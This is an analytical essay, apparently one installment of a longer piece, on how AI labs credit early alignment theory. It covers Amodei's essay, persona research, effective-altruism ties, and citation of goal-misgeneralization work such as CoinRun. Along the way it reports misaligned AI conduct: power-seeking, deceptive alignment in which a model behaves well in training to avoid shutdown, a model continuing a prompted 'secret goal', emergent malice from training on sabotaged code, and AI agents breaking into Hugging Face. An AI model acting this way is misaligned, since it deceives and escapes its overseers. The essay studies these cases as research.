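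In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the view that AI systems can't turn on people because companies train them to obey. He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. The usual argument for this second view, as he describes it, is that developers train a model to achieve many goals in many environments, and gaining power helps with nearly all of those goals. On this argument, the model learns either to want power or to reason its way towards it. It then treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there, at people's expense.

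He has two main objections. The first is that people mistake a "vague conceptual argument" for proof, when nobody can predict from first principles how a model will generalise across millions of environments. The second is that the argument assumes a machine fixed on a single, coherent, narrow goal. In his account, real models inherit many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and later training selects among them.

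Amodei writes that the argument is at least 20 years old "and probably much earlier". This is generous, since Omohundro's paper was about 18 years old at the time. The version Amodei describes is also newer than Omohundro's, which considered what would be useful to almost any system with goals and didn't depend on a theory about what systems learn in training. Amodei's objection about generalisation therefore applies mainly to a step that later writers added, but his objection about single-minded goals does apply to the original.

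In that passage he names none of the people who made the argument. Elsewhere in the essay he names people on both sides, so its style doesn't explain the omission. In a footnote he names Yann LeCun as someone who thinks AI can't go rogue. In the section on terrorism he quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which he says had a "profound impact" on him when he read it 25 years earlier. He thinks Joy was too pessimistic but "surprisingly prescient".

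Someone looking for a motive could point out that praising Joy does Anthropic no harm, while naming Bostrom or Yudkowsky would remind customers and officials of a movement that many of them distrust. The omission may also be innocent. So many people have made the power-seeking argument that naming one might have seemed arbitrary. Amodei had also just criticised "doomerism", his term for treating AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", and may not have wanted to attach names to an insult. The omission is suggestive, but it isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

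Amodei's criticism of doomerism is much clearer boundary-work than anything in the 2016 paper. He complains of language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and religion was also one of Tyndall's rivals. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a neat story can turn out wrong. That rule would exclude most of the early theorists, philosophers, regulators and most of his readers. He may be right that building models teaches humility about predicting them. But the people who build them every day mostly work for companies that sell them, so the rule favors people who stand to gain from being believed. He does add that many people have thought about AI risk soberly for years.

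Amodei's conclusion is not far from the theorists'. He accepts what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic position, in which some models will behave strangely, some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of it will be destructive. For example, a model might conclude from its reading that it should exterminate humanity because people eat animals. He thinks people can see the danger without needing one particular story about how it happens. MIRI could fairly reply that it had worried about intelligent, goal-directed and poorly controlled machines all along.

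Amodei's views on slowing down have also changed. In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", although he saw room for a slight moderation. He also wrote that month that much more significant action might become justified if stronger evidence of concrete danger appeared. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". A change of policy after such evidence is consistent with what he wrote in January. MIRI has wanted governments to suspend frontier research since 2024, so its supporters might call the September essay a belated concession. But the change doesn't show that he now accepts the argument about power-seeking, or that he took his new position from MIRI.

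### Who gets credit for personas

Amodei writes that models have many humanlike motivations. He credits this finding to "our researchers" and refers to Anthropic's work on introspection and personas. A footnote mentions a hypothesis that the mechanisms behind Claude, Anthropic's model, first arose as ways of simulating characters. He says Anthropic is working on ways to test it but doesn't say who proposed it, so a reader could easily assume that Anthropic did.

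Four weeks later, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explained the idea to researchers. (Olah also co-wrote "Concrete Problems".) A language model first learns to predict text. To continue a story in which two colleagues secretly want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

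The idea explains some puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code without being asked, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was much the same. Marks and colleagues think training changes the model's picture of what sort of person the Assistant is. Someone who sabotages code unprompted is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions.

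The Anthropic paper is unusually direct about credit. It states, "We claim no originality for the ideas presented here", and cites six earlier discussions. One is by janus, the pseudonymous LessWrong author of the 2022 post "Simulators", whom the paper cites again when it introduces the word "persona". For this paper, then, it is wrong to suspect Anthropic of taking the idea from LessWrong and hiding its origin.

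However, they acknowledge only that others discussed the idea earlier, which leaves open where they themselves learned it. Ngo went further a day later. He listed janus and nostalgebraist, another of the six, among outsiders who had developed ideas about personas, and said that Anthropic's interpretability team was picking up some of these ideas. The LessWrong post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* says the persona selection model "builds on" an observation that "Simulators" develops at length. Both accounts are plausible, but neither writer gives evidence of who read what, and with six earlier sources the idea could have arrived in several ways.

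Credit to janus isn't credit to early theory, which ended around 2016. "Simulators" argued that language models fit badly into older categories such as agent, oracle and tool, so it was partly a criticism of how earlier writers had thought about AI. The acknowledgement also doesn't prove that Anthropic admits a debt to MIRI, which is an institute and not the website where "Simulators" was published.

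Comparing the essay with the research post is a fair way to test whether Anthropic tells different audiences different things. The two differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other. Amodei credits his researchers with findings, and Anthropic's researchers did run experiments on personas. Marks and colleagues say the underlying idea isn't originally theirs. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for the general public, links to the full post at the top. The general reader of Amodei's essay gets a more flattering impression than the specialist does, but the correction is easy to find.

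How later papers cite these two texts may matter more than what either one says. Marks and colleagues say that part of their goal is to "articulate and name the idea", and later authors tend to cite whoever named an idea. They relabel it openly, but the new name can still make its origins harder to see. In a few years a paper may cite only their 2026 post, even though they said the idea wasn't theirs. Similarly, people now cite "Concrete Problems" for problems that it partly credited to others.

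Marks and colleagues also describe an unwelcome influence of early theory. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's later training had encouraged this goal, and think the model was imitating stories about AI takeover. If so, the paperclip story influenced a modern system through its training data, but this confirms nothing about what a machine with its own goals would do. Amodei has a similar worry about science fiction in which AI systems rebel.

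### Laboratories that claim the debt

A remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggests that laboratories do not always gain by keeping their distance from early alignment theory. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

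This is a strong lineage claim, but it concerns people and money. Altman didn't say that OpenAI used any of MIRI's mathematics. His praise was also double-edged. Yudkowsky, OpenAI's fiercest critic, had spent years warning people not to build such systems, and Altman was telling him that he had sped up their development and was partly responsible for OpenAI. The claim may well be true, and the founders and early investors of both companies could help check it by saying how they met and what persuaded them.

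Google DeepMind's long 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is more typical. It traces misalignment mainly to "specification gaming", which is close to reward hacking, and to "goal misgeneralization", a term that Ngo considers an unhelpful way to translate an older alignment idea for machine learning researchers. It also assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, which is closer to Christiano's view of takeoff than to Yudkowsky's. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had read MIRI researchers on agent foundations, so the paper's departures from the older work are unlikely to come from ignorance of it.

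A laboratory can also benefit from the word "alignment" while owing little to the people who made it popular. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman, another author of "Concrete Problems", giving reasons to regard WebGPT as an alignment project. WebGPT let a language model search the internet, and the argument was roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, and ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code. Ngo is a critic of this period and is partly relying on memory. But if he is right, OpenAI had a reason to emphasise its connection with alignment when recruiting, and a reader should check the connections it claims as carefully as any it leaves out.

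### The case for distance

The best defence of the laboratories is that their methods changed. Ngo agrees, though he has no wish to defend them. He calls the move towards empirical work a partial paradigm shift, names "Concrete Problems" as an early step in it, and thinks much of what followed did harm. MIRI's agenda was about what an ideal agent would do, while Amodei and colleagues considered what a cleaning robot would do and proposed experiments to find out. Calling their work a continuation of MIRI's would have misled machine learning researchers about what they were being asked to work on.

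A writer can also disagree with an argument without denying its influence. Amodei gives the power-seeking argument a full paragraph and calls it the "intellectual basis" of predictions that AI will destroy humanity. He would hardly explain it so carefully if he wanted readers to forget it. He owes his opponents a fair summary, and on the whole he gives one. Because the essay is for the general public, it doesn't need a bibliography as well.

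This defence is weaker for the problem than for the method, because Amodei can reject the theorists' reasoning and still have learned from them that misaligned AI was worth worrying about. We can't tell from his essay whether he did. The influence he describes is Joy's, and he read Joy about three years before Bostrom published the paperclip story, so his worry about terrorists with powerful technology has a documented source outside early alignment theory. The first place to look for a source of his worry about machines that act on their own would be the 2014 discussion with Yudkowsky.

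## How to read laboratories' statements about effective altruism and the rationalist movement

Journalists ask the head of an AI company whether he is an effective altruist, but rarely ask where an argument about power-seeking came from. Their question is about membership, so he can truthfully answer no even if effective altruists supplied much of his company's early money and staff, or some of its ideas. Public denials mostly concern people and money, so they are poor evidence about where a company's ideas came from.

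A person can have ties to effective altruism without thinking highly of MIRI's research. Dario Amodei signed a giving pledge run by effective altruists in about 2010 and later advised Open Philanthropy, yet he was one of the advisers who found most of MIRI's papers unimpressive.

A tie to effective altruism isn't necessarily a tie to early alignment theory either. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the movement's focus on AI owes much to the rationalists around Yudkowsky, and the two groups overlap heavily in members and ideas. An effective altruist at a laboratory may therefore have learned early theory secondhand, but may also have joined the movement because of global poverty or factory farming.

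### The ties on record

DeepMind's debt is the easiest to describe. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) recounts that the co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to America to look for money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the conference that MIRI's predecessor helped to host. There Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into the company.

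This supports Altman's remark that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding. But that help was an introduction, and Thiel's reported motives had little to do with alignment. A LessWrong *Book review* of the same book says Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian, and that he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

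Anthropic has more of these ties. EA Forum's *Anthropic* lists the early investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, led a first round of $124 million, which Dustin Moskovitz joined. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's best-known donor, led a second round of $580 million. Spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that most of the initial funding came from effective altruists. That may well be right, but the first round also included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the list doesn't give individual amounts.

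Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. A Wall Street Journal count, relayed in Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, found that at least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives had signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income, among them the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Fifty people would be about 1% of Anthropic's current workforce of more than 5,000, but the figure is a minimum, it includes investors and former staff, and many sympathisers never sign. The count is better evidence of effective altruism's presence among the company's leaders than among its staff as a whole.

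The trust that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors is another link to effective altruism. In March 2025 its members included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, who runs a charity that GiveWell has long funded. Bahl's own link to the movement is doubtful, because she worked in global health before it existed and GiveWell's funding of her charity doesn't make her a member. In *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*, Arvinte (2026) lists Paul Christiano among the first five trustees. That source relays an attack by the New York Post, so it needs checking.

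None of this establishes intellectual influence. Spiked's commentary also claims that Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, embeds the movement's principles. The movement could plausibly have influenced the document through Amanda Askell, a philosopher who signed the pledge early and helps to write the constitution. Showing that it did would require drafts, or a passage whose wording matches an effective altruist text and not the large body of moral philosophy that the constitution and effective altruist writing both draw on.

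### The Wired profile and the argument over it

In a March 2025 Wired profile of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the terminology. Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

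In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, the pseudonymous burner2 (2025) called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic had no strong ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. burner2 accepted that she and her brother might not identify with effective altruism, but thought they could have said that its principles motivate many people at Anthropic. burner2 suspected that playing down the ties was a communications decision, made because the name had become unpopular.

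Several people who replied defended the two women. One argued that people can care about doing good without belonging to a social community, and that pledges more than ten years old don't show what anyone believes now. They also pointed out that the quotations came to 44 words, and that the article itself described the links. Others thought it unfair to assume that someone is an expert because her husband is, or to infer a pattern from one interview when nobody knew exactly what Wired's reporter had asked.

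The most useful reply came from an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist. They called the company vastly more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, but vastly less so than an effective altruist organisation. They thought the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture" in isolation, but sympathised with anyone trying to look good to a journalist looking for damning remarks. Because employees have some reason to protect their company, the admission that the quotations were misleading deserves more weight than the expression of sympathy.

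The critics had interests too. Members of the forum stood to gain if Anthropic acknowledged its connection to effective altruism, and also if the company prospered. One critic worried that if organisations take staff and money from a movement without saying so, people will undervalue the movement and stop supporting it. Another participant guessed that effective altruists' shares in Anthropic might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more, and a third replied that so much money gave the movement a conflict of interest whenever it judged the company.

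### What changed, and when

A year later, Daniela Amodei spoke more warmly in Time, comparing her position to that of people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but "don't have a political affiliation". On the effective altruism forum, *anormative's quick takes* compared this with the Wired quotation and called the change notable. Amodei still denied belonging, but in what Time printed she acknowledged some overlap and did not repeat that the term was outdated.

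The test is to put such statements next to the events that changed what the name cost.

| When | What happened to the name | What the Amodeis said |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | It cost little | Dario signs the pledge, about 2010; Daniela's wedding website praises effective altruism, 2017 |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses | |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman, who soon returns | |
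| March 2025 | | Daniela calls the term outdated |
| Autumn 2025 | Trump's AI adviser attacks Anthropic | Dario defends the company against charges of political bias |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out | Daniela grants an overlap but no affiliation |
| September 2026 | A memo against effective altruism circulates in the White House | Press reports repeat Dario's denial that he is a member |

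The FTX case fits the reputational explanation best. Bankman-Fried had championed effective altruism and said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. A company whose second funding round he had led had an obvious reason to avoid discussing effective altruism.

However, the evidence for a change of tone depends heavily on the wedding website, which said the couple were "both excited about effective altruism". Some forum members thought quoting it was unfair, while another replied that Daniela's opinion of the movement was a public matter because she was about to have great power over other people's lives. Dario's note when he signed the pledge said only that giving was part of his mission to make the world better, and the movement had not yet settled on its name. Time wrote that the Amodeis had "never publicly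 embraced" the label. If that is right, they were already keeping some public distance before the label could hurt them, and FTX explains less of their later distance.

The board crisis probably made matters worse. One forum member wrote that people in Silicon Valley's AI companies widely believe the board fired Altman for effective altruist reasons. He thought they were wrong, since one of the necessary votes came from a director who, as far as he knew, had no connection to the movement. Even if it was false, the belief could still damage reputations, and it was common among Anthropic's potential hires and customers.

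But separating the effect of the crisis from that of FTX requires a statement from the year between them. A New York Times feature from July 2023, excerpted in *Linkpost*, describes staff wearing effective altruism conference merchandise at the office. This shows that some employees weren't hiding the connection eight months after FTX collapsed, but not how the company chose to describe it.

Politics is the weakest of the three explanations for the Wired remarks, because the main attacks came afterwards. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw the company's people as "doomers". That autumn, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI". Amodei replied publicly, citing studies that had found Anthropic's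 models no more biased than others. The quarrel at that point was more about regulation and political bias than about effective altruism. In March, two months into Trump's term, Anthropic's leaders may already have expected trouble, but that is a guess.

The warmer remark is even harder to explain by politics. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth recalls reporting Time's cover story on Anthropic while the Pentagon was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before given to an American company. Daniela Amodei's comparison probably appeared in that story. If so, she spoke more warmly of effective altruism when her company's relations with the government were at their worst.

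By September the attacks were naming effective altruism. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo in which a Trump political adviser said the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put Dario Amodei at its foundation. Official Defense Department accounts spread a slogan that set Americanism against effective altruism, according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026). The adviser exaggerated Amodei's role. Amodei was an early supporter, the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, but William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded that organization, and Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell.

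Curi and Caputo add that Anthropic "has been working to distance itself" from the movement. Their evidence includes the two Wired quotations, which were eighteen months old by then, though a reader could easily take the distancing as the company's response to the memo. They don't mention the warmer quotation.

People in anormative's thread offered another explanation for the change, that readers had laughed at the Wired remarks too much for Anthropic to keep repeating them. This is also a reputational motive, and it fits what she dropped. But concern for reputation could explain both the cold statement and the warm one, so it explains little, and the thread contains no evidence that ridicule changed her mind. She may have given a better answer the second time.

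### Recruits and donors

Anthropic also has reasons to keep the connection, including recruitment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about AI risk, announced his new job on the effective altruism forum in a post titled *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. People like him read that forum and know whom Anthropic has hired before. In the argument over the Wired profile, one participant guessed that the two women would be sad if 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, began telling people not to work at Anthropic. Another wanted the charity to stop listing Anthropic's jobs and effective altruism conferences to exclude the company. 80,000 Hours had ranked well above Yudkowsky's writing in Open Philanthropy's survey, so Anthropic could have lost recruits if the charity had dropped its listings.

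The prospect of donations also encourages people to link Anthropic to the movement. All seven of the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and charities close to the movement can expect some of it. According to Madata, The Economist estimated that just 10% of three co-founders' wealth would be about $6 billion. The charities therefore have a reason to describe the founders as their own people, and employees who took the job partly to give money away may like that description too.

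Daniela Amodei may have settled on "overlap" because the word lets effective altruists feel recognised and lets investors take it to mean that the company has no affiliation with them. It may also be the most accurate word available. One sceptic in anormative's thread thought the new position was closer to the truth than the old one.

By the time of the share sale, some of the people Anthropic might have wanted to please had turned against it. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on its first day of trading. Meanwhile, Daniela Amodei told the audience at Nasdaq that Anthropic was unusual because it put safety first. She could say the company was concerned about AI risk, as investors had already read in the prospectus, without mentioning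 the movement many of its first employees came from.

### Leaving a movement and avoiding its name

The timing test is limited because FTX's collapse gave people two reasons to drop the label at once. The label began to hurt their reputations, and anyone appalled by the fraud, or by how many effective altruists had trusted Bankman-Fried, had a sincere reason to leave. Either reason would produce warm statements before November 2022 and cool ones after it, so the dates make a reputational motive plausible but don't distinguish it from an honest change of mind.

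The individual sentences are easier to defend. A personal break with the movement fully explains "I don't identify with that terminology", and nothing on record contradicts it. It also explains the comparison with politics. It doesn't explain "I'm not the expert", because she would still know about the movement after leaving it. She may have been speaking modestly, but it seems at least as likely that she wanted to end an unwelcome line of questions. "Outdated" is an odd description of a name that was still in the job title of one of the company's trustees.

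Askell's remark is about the organisation, so her own feelings about the movement can't show whether it is true. A company can employ many effective altruists without making their philosophy a theme of its work, just as a hospital can employ many Catholics. Still, a reader who relied only on her remark would badly underestimate Anthropic's connection to the movement, given who founded, funded and oversaw the company.

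Some critics describe laboratory employees in ways that an honest denial can't disprove. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that Anthropic's newly rich employees are open effective altruists, or "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. An employee who says she isn't an effective altruist can be placed in the second group. The founders' statements between leaving OpenAI and November 2022, in interviews, job advertisements or letters to investors, would be better evidence. If they were already avoiding the label while they were taking Bankman-Fried's money, the later exposure of his fraud can't be why they started.

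## How to read credit and citation in academic papers

A company can benefit from an idea even if nobody believes it had the idea first, but a university researcher mostly can't. In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and in return get recognition from colleagues for original work. That recognition leads to jobs, grants and prizes. Because only new work counts as original, nearly all the credit goes to whoever colleagues believe was first, even if someone else later works out the same result independently.

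Two or more people often make the same discovery independently, which Merton (1963) called a "multiple". He noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had themselves independently and repeatedly discovered this pattern over the previous century and a half. So if two alignment papers contain the same idea and neither cites the other, both sets of authors may be honest.

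This system gives academics reasons both to mention early theory and to leave it out. If the only earlier statement of an idea is a forum post, leaving it out makes a paper look more original, and few reviewers will have read the post. But references can also raise a paper's standing. In "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977), the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued that authors cite partly to persuade, and so choose work their intended readers already respect. A reference list therefore reflects both what an author used and who the author expects to read the paper. An alignment researcher who met an idea on LessWrong may cite a famous mathematician who said something similar decades earlier, because reviewers will have heard of the mathematician.

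### How sources disappear

People can also stop citing an idea's source because the idea has become common knowledge, without meaning to withhold credit. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". For example, physicists don't cite Newton every time they mention gravity.

This explanation is flattering to early theorists because it makes a lack of citations a sign of success, but it is easy to overuse. *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short commentary that discusses the concept, warns that invoking obliteration without knowing how common it is only explains "one unknown by another".

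In *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2012) tried to measure how often articles use an idea without citing its source. She collected 1,040 articles that used some form of the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategies", which comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on game theory. (Such a strategy is one that no rival can displace once nearly everyone follows it.) She found that the share of articles that used the phrase without citing a source publication peaked at 62% in 2002 and was 53% in 2008. The share was lower when she read the passages and counted only those with no citation at all, because some authors had cited somebody else's work next to the phrase. A name missing from a bibliography may just mean that the author sent readers to a later source.

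Merton attributed the neglect of his early work on focus groups to obliteration. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, checked the citations and found that they didn't fit this explanation. They looked more like those of a "sleeping" source, one that is neglected until later researchers rediscover it. The same check would be useful for MIRI. If machine learning researchers stopped citing MIRI because they had fully absorbed its ideas, their earlier papers should cite it. If they never cited it, the lack of citations has some other explanation.

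### From "daemons" to inner alignment

One idea from early theory has changed its name several times, and its authors left unusually good records. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons", which can arise when a process searches through many possible programs for one that does well at a task. The winning program may itself plan towards a goal, and that goal only needs to have produced good results during the search. The usual example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love and sometimes decide not to have children.

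With support from MIRI, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed this into a framework for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained model a "mesa-optimizer" if it searches internally for outputs that score well on its own objective. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers want. The inner alignment problem is to make the model's own objective match the training objective.

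They give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would do equally well in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find those objects instead of the doors.

Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, and the same might be true of a neural network that behaves as if it had a goal. This makes the idea hard to test. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a formal specification of optimization to check a network against, and called their work speculative.

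### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked for a failure they could observe from outside the agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or flails about has a different problem, which is that its abilities haven't carried over.

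Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, written τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it was a "device" following fixed rules. The agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that pursuit of a goal explains its path better than fixed rules do. In a small grid world, they scripted paths of different types and calculated the probability that each came from a goal-directed agent. It was 99.99% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and about 7% for aimless ones. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in anything more complicated, so for the main experiments they had to judge the agents' goals from behaviour.

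The best known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It failed this way much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

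To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and in 950 test images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to that estimate. Two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so neither "it wanted to go right" nor "it wanted the wall" describes the whole system.

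Retellings omit this detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the agent went to the coin's original location, and its behavior does look that way until someone removes the wall.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind. Their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it hit the coin only by accident. (The agent in the original experiment missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may have responded to the coin somewhat.) They also found the problem without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, where it was supposed to request the missing values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?"

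The replication is reassuring but not independent, since Shah had advised Langosco and colleagues and suggested the name "goal misgeneralization" to them. Independent checks seem to be rare in the field. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result fits Merton's account of priority, in which researchers get little credit for being second.

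### Who cited whom

| Earlier source | Hubinger and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on optimization daemons | Cited, with the hope of replacing the term | Cited as an early "non-academic" discussion | Not cited |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Their own paper | Cited as perhaps the first to make the distinction explicit, along with a forum post | Cited for mesa-optimization |
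| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Cited | Cited | Cited |
| MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility | Cited | Cited | Not cited |
| LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts | Several | Several, including two that suggested experiments | Two, on other subjects |

Langosco and colleagues plainly derived their work from the alignment literature. They took one experiment from a 2020 forum post by Hubinger and another from a 2019 post by Barnett, and credited both. They also wrote that goal misgeneralization had not been the focus of any previous "academic" work. The word "academic" let them claim to be first and still acknowledge the forum, and as far as these documents show, the claim is fair. The credits are in the version they published at a major machine learning conference, so evidently a paper could cite LessWrong and still get past reviewers. (The paper even contains a small multiple. Langosco and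 Koch had each thought of demonstrating the effect before they worked together.)

Shah and colleagues don't cite Yudkowsky, but this is less suspicious than it looks. They cite Bostrom several times on catastrophic risk and cite two Alignment Forum posts, so they weren't avoiding early theorists or forums. For the idea itself they cite the 2019 paper, much as some of McCain's biologists cited someone other than Maynard Smith.

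Elsewhere, the paper describes a "deceptive model" that behaves well in training because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. This closely resembles Bostrom's "treacherous turn" of 2014, and Hubinger and colleagues had already given a whole section to "deceptive alignment". The passage credits neither. This is a real omission, but the paper cites both works for other points, so leaving them out here would be a poor way to hide anything.

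Later papers show how readers can lose track of an idea's original source. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Hubinger and colleagues for outer alignment and Shah and colleagues for goal misgeneralization. *AI Deception* (2025) defines the inner alignment problem with a citation to a 2023 paper. Both papers give sources, but someone who follows only the nearest reference may never reach Yudkowsky. This can happen without anyone intending it. The 2019 authors did want to stop using his word "daemon", but they explained that it made the thing sound like a person. MIRI was paying for their research, so they had little reason to hide where the idea came from.

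Langosco and colleagues credit a 2010 machine learning paper by Singh and others with the observation that evolution gave animals substitute goals. Yudkowsky had written about this in 2007, but he wasn't the first to notice it either. His essay opens by quoting the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A supporter of Yudkowsky who complains that machine learning researchers left him out should be equally willing to mention Tooby and Cosmides.

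### Did the new name blur the idea?

Ngo gives "goal misgeneralization" as an example of alignment researchers wasting time, and sometimes confusing themselves, by adapting their concepts for machine learning researchers. "Misgeneralize" implies that the agent missed a correct way to generalise. Ngo thinks the real problem with inner misalignment is that correct generalisation "isn't a well-defined concept".

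One of Langosco and colleagues' own experiments supports him. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made shape more important than colour, so the researchers could call this a failure only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

But Shah and colleagues say almost the same thing as Ngo. They write that the feedback in these cases is "underspecified" rather than wrong, because several goals fit it equally well. His complaint therefore applies more to the name than to the research, and readers do seem to infer more from the name than the research supports. Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally, and they even apply it to an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around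 them. *AI Deception*, by contrast, describes goal misgeneralization as turning a substitute objective into "a persistent, independent goal". *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful, and treats mesa-optimization as a separate route to a bad goal, one that may conceal itself.

Nobody appears to have answered Ngo directly, but the two 2022 papers contain a reply. Hubinger and colleagues' definition required an internal search that nobody could check for. Langosco and colleagues say they chose a different term to avoid depending on a notion of optimization, and to stress the link with how models behave in unfamiliar conditions. Once researchers could look at behaviour, they could run experiments and test remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) used the same game to test a method that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and reported that it got the agent to go for the coin.

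The distinction between abilities and goals also matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo wrote to explain alignment to machine learning researchers, argues that giving an agent a better model of the world may make matters worse, because the agent will then pursue the wrong goal more competently. Ngo now thinks much less of the paper. His criticism deserves some weight because it counts against his own work, but this argument still looks sound. He concedes that machine learning terms probably helped with another alignment idea, "out-of-context reasoning", and that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise.

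Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the test's limit when they write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Their CoinRun result shows that the problem with the red doors can happen in a real system. But nobody showed that the agent was searching for anything, so a retrospective that presents the result as proof of the 2019 theory, let alone of Yudkowsky's daemons, claims too much.

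### Rival ancestors for the whole field

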